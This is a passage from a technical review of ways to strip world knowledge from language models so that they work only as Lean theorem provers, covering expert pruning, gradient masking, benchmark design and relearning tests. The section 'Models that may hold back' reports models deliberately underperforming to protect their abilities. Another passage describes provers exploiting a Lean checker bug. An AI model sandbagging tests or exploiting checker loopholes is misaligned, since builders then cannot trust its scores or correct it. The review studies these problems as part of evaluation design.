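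Other results also suggest that knowledge is spread across many experts. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) deleted a quarter of the experts in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and then briefly fine-tuned the model. Its accuracy on world knowledge fell from 65.6% to 64.2% when REAP chose the experts to delete, and to 63.6% when they were chosen at random. Jha found that the intact Qwen sent 49% to 60% of its gate weight on coding problems to experts that the deepest cut deletes. This share was almost the same for problems the pruned model solved and those it failed, so the failures didn't come from the loss of particular experts. Jha concludes that deep pruning causes a general loss of capacity.

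A score of zero can be as misleading as a high perplexity, because a model can fail a test without having lost the relevant knowledge. Qwen solved no AIME problems without its three super experts, but the other 6,141 experts were untouched and presumably still held most of what the model knew about mathematics. Similarly, a builder who tested only for ignorance of psychology could mistake a breakdown in the model's attention for the removal of that knowledge.

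Layer pruning caused losses that were hard to reverse, and training every weight on the lost skill restored only part of it. But this was for arithmetic and word problems, and it doesn't show that a pruned model would be equally slow to relearn about people. The good recovery on common-sense tests suggests the opposite. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that their edit fully removes memories, and they expect that memorised text would tend to resurface after further training.

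Jha did not run a relearning test on the lost general knowledge. Such a test would need an oracle model of the same size trained only on code, and would have to use questions about people and the world as well as perplexity on chat.

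## Confining unwanted knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Pruning a finished model rarely isolates one subject, so a builder can instead choose, before training, the only weights that text on that subject may update. After training, the builder sets those weights to zero.

A training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes a gradient for every weight. Gradient routing, named by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues in *Gradient Routing* (2024), blocks some of the gradients in the backward pass, depending on the text. In one test, the researchers trained a model of 303 million parameters on web pages. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient reach only one of the many numbers that the middle layers pass along. After training, the words most closely tied to that number were "California", followed by Oregon,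 Colorado, Texas and Florida, although the researchers had routed only "California".

Once part of a network specialises in something, related text tends to train the same part even if nobody has labelled it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It would help with huge training sets, where some labels are always missing or wrong.

### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, presented a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The builder first reserves some deletable weights in every layer. In the main experiment these belonged to one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. The builder then sorts the training text into three piles, and each pile follows its own rules:

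| Text | Weights used in the forward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Forget: clearly about the unwanted subject | All | Deletable only |
| Retain: clearly about something else | All except the deletable ones | Kept only |
| Unlabelled: everything else | All | All |

During training, forget text runs through the whole network, so the deletable weights can rely on grammar stored in the kept weights and learn only what is missing. Retain text runs with the deletable weights set to zero, which forces the kept weights to work without them. After training, the builder permanently sets the deletable weights to zero.

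The first experiment trained a network of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. To imitate labelling mistakes, the researchers left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When they left 20% of it unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the finished network predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary network trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, only about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the kept weights, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage also fell as the networks grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, the network's English was somewhat worse than with filtering.

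One possible reason so little leaks into the kept weights is that the gradient on a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds it. In a simplified example, if a Spanish sentence produces an activity of 1.0 in a deletable unit and 0.1 in a kept one, the same error changes the deletable unit's weight ten times as much. Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in a trained network and found that unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the deletable weights. But the kept weights still received updates from Spanish nearly as large as those from English, so the size of the updates doesn't fully explain the low leakage.

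The second experiment removed biology knowledge from a network of 254 million parameters trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of them from biology articles. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary network would have needed to reach the same loss. The aim is a high figure for biology and low figures for other subjects. The weak filter deleted biology articles, and the strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science.

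| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered networks beat the ordinary one on general knowledge because they used the computing saved on biology to train on other articles. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it also removed far more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the weak filter did. The results were similar when the researchers removed military history instead.

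In the relearning test, the SGTM network needed 350 updates to match the ordinary network's biology loss. The strictly filtered network also needed 350, the weakly filtered one needed 325, and an ordinary network treated with RMU needed 50. The SGTM network's 350 updates contained 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the roughly 137 million in the whole training set.

That comes close to removal, with some reservations. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered networks that they had stopped training early, so that all the networks were equally good at general knowledge. The SGTM network at first regained biology faster than the weakly filtered one. The networks were also too small to answer exam questions about biology, so Shilov and colleagues relied on loss for every result.

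### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

SGTM requires a new pretraining run. A method for mixture-of-experts models, published in October 2026, starts from a finished model instead. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, call it REX, and it has four steps:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert on the unwanted subject and on general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two. The copies become the removable experts, and the builder shrinks the originals' weights to between 30% and 70% of their size.
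2. Train on both kinds of text while attention, embeddings and other shared weights stay frozen. Unwanted text may update only the removable experts, and general text only the original ones. Both update the router. On general text, the removable experts are unavailable.
3. Add a penalty whenever the router sends too little unwanted text to the removable experts or ranks them too high on general text.
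4. Delete the removable experts, then apply a light round of RMU to some of the experts that remain.

For biology, steps 2 and 3 used at most 273 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning rows give accuracy after training on 250 million tokens of general instruction data with the life-science parts removed.

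| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Removable experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU on the original model, no deletion | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the removable experts put back, then deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

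Deletion alone left Qwen with about two thirds of its above-chance score, and Gemma with more than four fifths. Training the original experts on general text neither preserves their biology knowledge nor does much to remove it, and the frozen weights can't lose any. The removable experts clearly matter, though, since deleting the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 barely changed its score. The six settings paired each model with biology or computer security. In four of them, the copies never changed during training. The router learned to use them, while the originals shrank and adapted to general text.

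Jin and colleagues emphasise that putting the removable experts back into the cleaned Qwen raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they take this as evidence that the knowledge is stored in those experts. The restored experts may instead let the model bypass the damage from RMU when it processes biology text, while much of the knowledge sits in weights that the public model keeps. The fine-tuning results fit this second explanation, since the cleaned Qwen and Intern-S2 both returned almost exactly to their pre-RMU scores when fine-tuned without the removable experts.

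The last row, the headline result, applies to a company that fine-tunes the complete model in private and deletes the experts just before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the second-to-last row is closer to what they could recover with harmless data. The study did not include fine-tuning on biology, the attack that a relearning test requires.

Removing biology from Qwen cut its accuracy on ten biology and health subjects from 86.9% to 66.9% but did little harm elsewhere. Its accuracy on other academic subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%, and its score on GSM8K, the only mathematics test in the study, fell from 85.8% to 83.3%. Removing computer security from Gemma did more harm, cutting its GSM8K score from 71.4% to 53.6%, though fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

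### Labelling everything outside mathematics as the part to delete

The obvious way to build a formal-only reasoner with SGTM is to put Lean files in the retain pile and novels, news and conversation in the forget pile. Doubtful material, such as lecture notes and word problems, would go in the unlabelled pile rather than the retain pile. The deletable weights are switched off when the model trains on retain text, so absorption can't keep world knowledge in that text out of the kept weights.

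The labels can therefore be rough, which is the main advantage over filtering. In an earlier example, a classifier let 5.4 billion tokens of ordinary text into a mathematical corpus. If that text went into the unlabelled pile and leaked at the rate Spanish did, the kept weights would learn as much from it as from about 40 million tokens of ordinary text. The real figure would probably be higher, since mathematical English is much closer to ordinary English than Spanish is.

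Capacity is the bigger problem. In the Wikipedia experiment, a few percent of the network held a subject that made up 3.7% of the text. In the earlier example, mathematics was 2% of a collection of 550 billion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the collection suits a network of 27.5 billion parameters, and the share for mathematics would be 0.55 billion. The builder would delete the other 98% of the network. Training just the small part on just the mathematics would take about 2,500 times less computing, because both the network and the text are 50 times smaller.

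For that money, the builder gets some protection against bad labels and a general model from the same run that could translate problems into Lean. The forget data never updates the kept weights, so they learn nothing from it. With perfect labels, the prover would know only what a network trained on an allowlist knows.

With REX, the builder doesn't have to pretrain a model, but the forgetting is harder. The eight removable experts added to the original 256 make up only 3% of a layer, which is little room for a model's knowledge of people and the world. A builder could add more, since they are all deleted at the end. But the original experts would still have to lose most of what they know through neglect, and neglect left most of the biology knowledge in place.

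### Training proofs to run without the rest of the network

A builder can instead choose a small part of the network and train it to write proofs while the rest is switched off. This makes labelling easy, because the builder only has to recognise proofs, which a proof assistant can check.

A proving part that works on its own may still contain world knowledge. If novels and news update the whole network, the proving part also learns about people from them. The builder therefore has to keep all non-formal text from updating that part, which in a new pretraining run brings back the 2,500-fold waste. Doing so also gives up any benefit that general text gave provers like GPT-f.

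The idea makes more sense for a finished mixture-of-experts model, whose experts have already learned from general text. The builder would reverse REX by copying the experts that proofs use into a new set and training the copies on proofs with the originals unavailable. Deleting the originals would then remove most of their knowledge from the file instead of waiting for it to fade. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B kept nearly all its competition mathematics ability with a quarter of its experts, so the new set might need to be about that large. The router picks eight experts for every token, so with only eight copies it would always use the same ones.

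The rule for choosing copies would also have to change. REX ranks experts by the difference in use between the two kinds of text, so it passes over experts that both use heavily. That works when those experts stay in the model, but if the builder deletes the originals, the model loses experts it uses for proofs. The ratio rule ruined Jha's coding model in the same way, by removing experts it used for code. The builder should choose copies by use on proofs alone and add the few super experts that every task needs.

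Those copies carry some knowledge of people, as do the shared weights, which total roughly 3 billion parameters in a similar Qwen model. No published experiment has tried this reversal, with proofs or any other subject.

### Where grammar and ordinary logic end up

Proofs and conversations both depend on grammar, on words like "unless", and on following a chain of reasons. If only Lean files may update the kept weights, the deletable part will learn English grammar, and deleting that part will remove it. A prover that reads only Lean doesn't need English grammar. Proofs also teach logic, so the kept weights can learn their own version of it, which the model can use in the forward pass on ordinary text.

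A part that has to learn such basics from little text does badly. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested an older design called DEMix, which gives each subject its own expert in every layer and has no large shared expert. On children's stories sorted by topic, DEMix predicted the main topics only as well as an ordinary network a quarter of the way through training, and the smaller topics only as well as one 18% of the way through. Their own method, GRAM, adds small removable modules to a core that is always active. On both sets of topics, it did as well as an ordinary network about 95% of the way through training.

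GRAM also shows that a module can hold a formal language. In a network of 800 million parameters, one module learned Lisp, a programming language, from 40 million tokens while the core learned other languages. Deleting the module left the network about as weak at the module's subject as one trained without that subject. A Lean module would probably work the same way, but it would need the core, and GRAM's core was trained on 13 billion tokens of web pages.

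The builder could let both kinds of text update some of the same weights, but those weights would then hold some unwanted knowledge. In their biology experiment, Shilov and colleagues shared the embeddings and part of each layer, and also reserved more deletable units. Before deletion the network was much better at biology, with a penalty of 30% instead of 85%. After deletion the penalty was 88% instead of 99%, so more biology remained in the weights they kept.

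Absorption helps only partly with shared material. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, the GRAM network after deletion predicted the forgotten subjects as well as an ordinary network 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the equivalent figure was 85%. They warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate wanted from unwanted abilities cleanly when the two overlap heavily.

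A builder who wants the prover to read some English could use a program to generate millions of sentences such as "If no blue block is heavy, then no heavy block is blue". These teach grammar and inference but contain almost no information about people. The builder would put them in the retain pile with the proofs. Generated sentences have a much narrower range than mathematical prose, so the prover might still struggle with a textbook.

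## Checking that the model can still prove theorems

To measure how much proving ability a stripping method removes, a builder can give the same theorems to a general model before and after stripping and count the proofs that Lean accepts. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. *Unlearning as Ablation*, the closest proposal, is a position paper and reports no results. Builders will have to run the test themselves, and only loosely related experiments suggest what to expect.

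### The nearest substitutes

Most of these experiments test mathematics written in prose. *FN-Prune* (2026) compares ways of deleting experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The intact model solves 88.4% of the school word problems in GSM8K. When two earlier pruning methods each removed half its experts, it solved 51.2% and 62.0%. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of everyday common sense, fell only from 70.5% to about 68%.

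Trying to remove coding can also damage mathematics. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* tests a neuron-pruning method that could remove mathematics while keeping coding. Using it to remove coding and keep mathematics turned the model's output to nonsense, even with only 0.01% of neurons pruned. The paper suggests that the two skills may share neurons.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tracks mathematics scores while models forget and relearn other material. Its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began at 80.1% on GSM8K but only 9.0% on the harder MATH problems, so a loss on MATH would be hard to detect.

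The closest experiment with Lean, *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), trained a prover from scratch instead of stripping a general model. The prover learned from 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then from 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. After further practice on machine-translated statements, it proved 50.8% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F within 16 attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, which started from a general model, proves 88.1% within 32 attempts. General knowledge can't explain the whole gap, because the pretraining behind provers of that sort uses about a thousand times as much computing as everything Kripner and Straka did. Still, 50.8% is a useful floor, since a builder whose stripped model scores lower would have done better to train from scratch.

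### Running the comparison

A fair comparison needs at least three models: the general model, the stripped model, and a copy of the general model that received the same Lean training but kept its other knowledge. Without the copy, gains from Lean training could hide losses from stripping. The builder then takes four steps:

1. Fix the statements, the versions of Lean and Mathlib, and the program that checks the proofs.
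2. Give every model the same number of attempts, the same limit on output length and the same time limit in Lean.
3. Record how many attempts succeeded on each problem, not just whether one did.
4. Compare the models problem by problem.

Benchmark statements differ between versions, and some are wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, list five widely used versions of miniF2F and note that papers often don't say which they used. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as statements with a counterexample. When they corrected 20 unprovable statements, two provers that had solved none of them solved three and two, respectively.

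Unprovable statements lower both scores without helping the builder detect damage. Statements that are too weak do more harm, because a damaged model may still prove them and so appear intact. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports mismatches between the Lean and English versions of more than half of miniF2F's problems and offers a corrected set.

The checking program can also be wrong. Until version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let a tactic called `apply?` report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Kripner and Straka found that their interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they rechecked every proof as a separate file. Such loopholes can bias a comparison of the model before and after stripping. If the builder repairs the stripped model with reinforcement learning, the training may teach it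 a loophole that the original never learned, which would raise its score without making it better at proving theorems.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a proof only if it compiles without errors, contains no placeholder such as `sorry`, and includes the target statement word for word. The last condition stops a model from proving an easier theorem instead. The paper uses Lean 4.9.0, which predates the fix to `apply?`, so a builder who copies these rules should use a newer version.

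The same number of attempts can take different amounts of computing. Goedel-Prover-V2 can correct a failed proof over several rounds, reprocessing a long history each time. Leang and colleagues estimate that 184 such attempts take slightly more computing than 1,024 fresh attempts by their own prover. A pruned model also takes less computing to run than the original. The builder should therefore report results both for equal numbers of attempts and for equal amounts of computing.

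A model that has lost much of its English may fail to follow an instruction like "complete the following proof" even if it can still prove the theorem. Giving every model only the Lean statement avoids mistaking lost English for lost proving ability.

### How repeated attempts hide a loss

If a model has probability p of proving a theorom on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one proof in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose stripping halves p from 20% to 10%. With 8 attempts, the chance of success falls from 83% to 57%. With 32 attempts, it falls only from 99.9% to 96.6%, so the loss is much harder to see.

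| Chance per attempt | Within 8 attempts | Within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 96.6% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 47.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |

Published scores are commonly based on 32 attempts per problem, and some on 8,192. The model that dropped from 20% to 10% would need an average of ten attempts instead of five to find its first proof, which doubles the compute. The lower rows show that tests with many attempts can still reveal a loss on hard problems, where neither model is close to certain success.

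The success rate on a single attempt can also mislead in the opposite direction. On a test of two theorems, the model's chance of success per attempt might be 30% on one and 5% on the other before stripping, and 50% and zero afterwards. The average success rate per attempt would rise from 17.5% to 25%, but the expected share of theorems proved within 32 attempts would fall from about 90% to 50%. Something similar can happen in training. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) compares two ways of training a prover that ended with nearly the same success rate on one attempt, although one of them better preserved the success rate within 32 attempts.

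The same 32 attempts provide both measurements, since the share of all attempts that succeed is an estimate of the single-attempt rate.

### What 244 problems can detect

Leang and colleagues' smaller prover, with 4 billion parameters, proved 86.1% of miniF2F's test problems within 32 attempts, or 210 of 244. The standard error of that score is:

```
√(0.861 × 0.139 / 244) ≈ 0.022
```

The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, from roughly 82% to 90%. If a builder compared two such scores as if they came from different sets of problems, they would have to differ by about 6 points, or 15 problems, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

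Pairing the results improves on this, because problems that both models solve, or both fail, drop out of the calculation. If stripping had no effect, each problem whose result changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. With six changed results, the probability that all six would be losses or all six gains is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With five, it is 6.3%, so the smallest loss the test can detect is 6 problems, or 2.5 points.

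Some problems will change by luck, however, and every chance gain raises the bar.

| Problems gained | Losses needed | Net loss | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 | 5.3 |

These are the smallest observed losses that would count as significant, but the true loss must be larger for the test to be reasonably sure of detecting it. With about ten chance gains, the test would detect a true loss of around 17 problems, or 7 percentage points, four times out of five. A result of "no significant difference" on miniF2F is therefore compatible with a loss that a user would notice.

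Running the intact model twice shows how many results change by luck alone. The total number of problems solved may vary less than the results on individual problems. Kripner and Straka repeated their reinforcement learning three times, and the resulting provers scored between 51.2% and 51.6% on miniF2F's validation problems, a difference of one problem. The builder should use those validation problems to decide how much to strip from the model, and save the test problems for the final measurement. Otherwise the chosen setting will tend to be one that scored well on the test by luck.

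### Choosing the theorems

The most useful problems are ones that the intact model solves some of the time. miniF2F, which draws on school competitions, is now too easy for the strongest systems, and Seed-Prover reportedly solves 99.6% of it. PutnamBench, which now has 672 university competition problems, is too hard for smaller provers. Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 43 of them within 32 attempts, so at most 43 problems could show a loss. A builder should test the intact model first, drop the problems it always or never solves, and then run it again for the comparison with the stripped model. Reusing the first runs would make problems that the intact model solved by luck look like losses.

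Both sets have been public for years, and a model may have been trained on the solutions. Kripner and Straka point out that most open provers' training data is undisclosed, so nobody can check it for leaked problems. Leang and colleagues rewrote the miniF2F statements to test for memorised answers, and every prover they tried scored lower. Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 88.1% to 83.6%, and their own larger model from 89.8% to 85.0%. The drop is not a clean measure of leakage, because some rewritten statements may be harder. Their own provers had also been trained on statements altered in the same way.

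Leaked proofs may not cancel out when the same model is tested before and after stripping, because stripping can change how much the model remembers. For example, the weight edit by Merullo and colleagues nearly stopped a model from reciting memorised text. If a similar edit erased a memorised proof, the score would fall even if the model could reason as well as before. Conversely, a repair stage that trained on web solutions could teach the model the proofs again.

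Recent statements are a better defence. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collects the gaps that mathematicians have marked `sorry` in 78 public Lean projects. Its January 2026 snapshot holds 5,663 gaps, and the team tested models on 1,000 recent ones. A builder would want gaps newer than all of the model's training data, including any data used for repair.

The scores are low. Gemini Flash 3 filled 10.8% of the gaps in one attempt and 20.5% within 32 attempts. Kimina-Prover filled 1.8% and 7.7%, though it was trained on whole theorems rather than on gaps in existing proofs. A fixed list of Lean's automatic tactics, with no model, filled 8.4%. It is important to remove those gaps before the test, because even a badly damaged model could fill many of them by trying the same few tactics everywhere.

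Library lemmas offer shorter and more varied problems. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a system that generated lemmas missing from Mathlib and produced 1,506 proofs that Lean accepted. The researchers cleaned up six lemmas and submitted them to Mathlib, whose maintainers had merged three and rejected one as redundant when the paper was written. A builder could also test the model on lemmas recently added to Mathlib, using a version from just before each addition so that the model can't prove a lemma by citing it.

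### Unfamiliar definitions

A prover could keep its scores on all these problems and still become brittle. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes 150 exercises from the Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds ideas such as limits from its own definitions instead of Mathlib's. It pairs each exercise with an equivalent version that uses Mathlib's definitions. Human experts had to correct 33 of these Mathlib versions.

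The table shows the percentage of exercises that each model solved. The provers had 128 attempts and the general models had 8, so only the drops are roughly comparable between the two groups.

| Model | Mathlib definitions | Tao's definitions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 72.7 | 49.3 | 23.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 70.7 | 37.3 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 69.3 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
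| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 50.0 | 22.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.7 | 46.0 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 22.7 |

Two of the three general models lost much less than the provers. This may mean broad training helps a model work with definitions it hasn't seen. But the general models are also much larger, and the third, DeepSeek-V3.2, lost nearly as much as the best prover. If broad training does help, a stripped model could pass miniF2F and fail here.

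Taylor and colleagues also tested the provers without the local definitions. Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B) fell from 49.3% to 30.0%, while Kimina-Prover fell only from 22.0% to 20.0%, which suggests that Kimina-Prover made little use of the definitions. A builder can run the same test to check whether a stripped model still uses the definitions it is given.

### Long proofs

Research proofs often need lemmas that nobody has added to the library. In *AutoformBench* (2026), the prover works in a folder of Lean files, can search Mathlib and compile its work, and must build any missing theory itself. The rules forbid it from changing the theorem or adding axioms. When the conversation grows too long, the system condenses it so the prover can continue. If the prover gives up before using 10% of its budget, the system prompts it to keep working.

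This tests whether a model can organise a long project, which short competition problems barely measure. A formal-only reasoner that can't read the written instructions will fail for reasons unrelated to proof. The builder could replace the instructions with a Lean file of definitions and unproved lemmas, and allow only the tools the model has learned to use.

### Proofs with minimal notation

If a stripped model does worse in Lean, it may have lost lemma names, which are fairly easy to teach again, or the ability to reason, which is not. A test with hardly any notation or library helps to separate these. In May 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, presented ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks on which they tested 24 models. Most use a small proof language whose rules fit in a short prompt, and the symbols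 have no outside meaning. A problem of this kind might be:

```
given:   p → q,   q → r,   not r
prove:   not p
```

The proof supposes p and derives q and then r, which contradicts "not r". In other tasks, the model checks a proof or fills in missing steps, and a few tasks use plain equations instead of logic.

ProofGrid distinguishes models that score similarly on ordinary tests. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87% and 92% on a set of competition problems, but they scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively on one ProofGrid proof-writing task. The strongest models do well on several of the simpler tasks, but none has solved the hardest ones.

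Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checker allows small slips of notation and records the first real error. They used it to find that leading models often plan a proof well but make mistakes in carrying it out. Models also wrote steps that they rejected when asked about the same step on its own. Both results would help a builder work out what stripping has damaged. A stripped model that still plans well but makes more mistakes in carrying out its proofs may need only practice, while one that has begun to accept invalid steps has a more serious problem.

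None of the 24 models had been stripped, so ProofGrid's scores don't predict what stripping would do. The test also doesn't measure whether a model knows Mathlib, so it can supplement the Lean tests but not replace them.

### Models that may hold back

Lean rejects bad proofs, so they can't raise a model's score, but it can't distinguish a model that failed from one that didn't try. This matters if the model has information about what the score is for. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave three models a document saying that developers would remove the models' abilities if they scored high, then tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and coding.

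A plain notice had little effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 94.5% of GSM8K problems after reading it, and 94.7% when the notice threatened removal for low scores instead. Chaudhary then had another model repeatedly rewrite the notice to lower scores. With the rewritten notices, Haiku's score fell to 17.5%, GPT-4o-mini's from 93.2% to 39.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 23.2%.

The motive is less clear than the effect. At least one rewritten notice directly told the model not to exceed a certain score, so some of the drop could come from the model following instructions. Chaudhary argues that the models were trying to protect their abilities, partly because replacing their reasoning with reasoning from an ordinary run restored the right answer in 99.3% of cases. But the replacement reasoning already led to the right answer, so the swap would probably have worked whatever the motive.

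The models in the study date from 2024 and wrote no formal proofs. On coding, the task closest to formal proof, Haiku's score hardly changed and Llama's fell to zero. The study shows that some models can hide mathematical skill under strong prompting, but it doesn't show that they would do so in an ordinary test.

A model may have a reason to underperform on purpose in a retention test if the result decides what the builder removes. Suppose the builder plans to keep stripping until the proof score drops by five points. If a partly stripped model underperformed on purpose, the builder would stop early and leave more world knowledge in place. If the intact model did so, the later loss would look smaller than it was. The intact model is more likely to understand how its score will be used, because it still has all its knowledge of people.

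The simplest precaution is to keep the test's purpose out of the prompt and out of any files the model can open. If a model writes out its reasoning, the builder should read it or have another model read it. A keyword search missed about a fifth of the cases in which GPT-4o-mini held back on GSM8K, because the wording was indirect. The builder can also fine-tune each model briefly on a few easy proofs and test it again. If its score rises by much more than so little training could teach, that suggests the model already had the skill, though it may have been confused by the format rather than holding back.

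## Checking that the knowledge is gone and stays gone

Although Lean can confirm that a stripped model still proves theorems, no program can confirm that the model lacks a piece of knowledge. A tester can only try to bring the knowledge out, and failing to do so is little evidence that it is gone if the attempt was weak.

### Designing a relearning test

A relearning test needs training data, a learning rate, a stopping point and a model for comparison. The training data must not contain the answers to the test questions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses the Deeb and Roger test, with the attacker training on 80% of the forget set and the questions covering the other 20%. If training on some facts brings back others, those were probably still in the weights. *Erase or Hide* (2025) lets the attacker train on only 10% or 30%. Someone testing a prover should add novels,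 news and online conversations to the training data, since these are free to download.

A learning rate that is too low hardly changes the model, and one that is too high damages all its abilities. *Erase or Hide* tested three rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and reported the highest score the attacker reached. O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, but ran the attack four times, twice changing every weight and twice using LoRA, and reported the average. A builder worried about a determined attacker should instead report the attacker's most successful run.

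An attack can peak and then get worse, so the final score may understate what the attacker could recover. But the highest single score may be luck. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* deals with both problems by averaging neighbouring scores and taking the highest average. If the accuracy after five successive passes is 31%, 30%, 44%, 31% and 32%, the highest score is 44%, but the highest average of three neighbouring scores is about 36%, which is a fairer estimate.

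The choice of comparison model matters most, because the fine-tuning in a relearning test can itself teach what the test is supposed to detect. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 came out before these authors were invented, so it had no knowledge of them to recover. Training on 100 to 500 of the questions still significantly improved its performance on held-out questions about other authors, presumably because it had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

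O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to reduce their filtered models' knowledge further. They had a general model rewrite the dangerous biology papers with false information, then trained the filtered models on the results. This often raised the models' scores. They suspect that text that resembled biology writing was enough to help the models exploit patterns in the test.

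An oracle model shows how much of a gain comes from the attack's own training. Suppose the original model scored 70% on psychology questions, and the stripped model scores 26% before the attack and 48% after it, regaining half the points it had lost. If the same training takes an oracle from 25% to 43%, then 18 of the 22 regained points probably came from the training, and only four suggest leftover knowledge.

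The format of the training data also affects how easily a model relearns what was removed. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had done so from whole documents, then retrained each on both formats. Relearning tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who tries only one format could therefore miss an easy way to restore the knowledge.

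Two other kinds of test leave the weights alone. One searches for a string of tokens that brings the forgotten answers out when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues point out that such a string can carry information of its own. In one earlier attack, a string of 100 tokens brought a model to nearly 55% on about 1,300 questions with four options each:

```
information needed:    1300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55  ≈ 1430 bits
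room in the string:    100 × log₂ 32000      ≈ 1500 bits
```

This shows only that the answers could fit, since the attacker found the string using fewer than ten questions. As a further check, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used it to find a string. Putting this string before the questions raised the original Llama's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of that gain may come from better guessing rather than knowledge of biology.

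The other kind of test looks inside the network. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, finds the features in an image classifier that respond to a forgotten class and strengthens them while the classifier runs. If the classifier then recognises the class again, unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. This happened with most of the 12 unlearning methods tested. Image classes are much simpler than knowledge about people, but the approach would let a builder look for suppressed knowledge without fine-tuning the model.

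### How earlier tests differed

The relearning tests in earlier sections had very different conditions.

| Method tested | Attacker's training data | Length or stopping point | Measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Documents on dangerous biology | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Answers to questions |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | Medical research articles | Until loss matched an unfiltered model's | Loss on medical text |
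| DETER (Glarou and Jaggi) | Medical research articles | The same, with some runs to 16 million tokens | Loss on articles and on questions |
| K-FADE | Text from the forget set | 200 updates of eight texts | Answers to questions |
| Gradient sealing | Documents the defender had not used | Up to 150 updates | Answers to questions |
| Unlearning everything but one subject (Sasaki and colleagues) | General instructions and responses | 400 examples | Harmful requests answered |
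| Distillation (Lee and colleagues) | Korean text | 500 updates, best of ten learning rates | Performance in Korean |
| Selective Gradient Masking (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology articles | Until loss matched an ordinary network's | Loss on biology articles |
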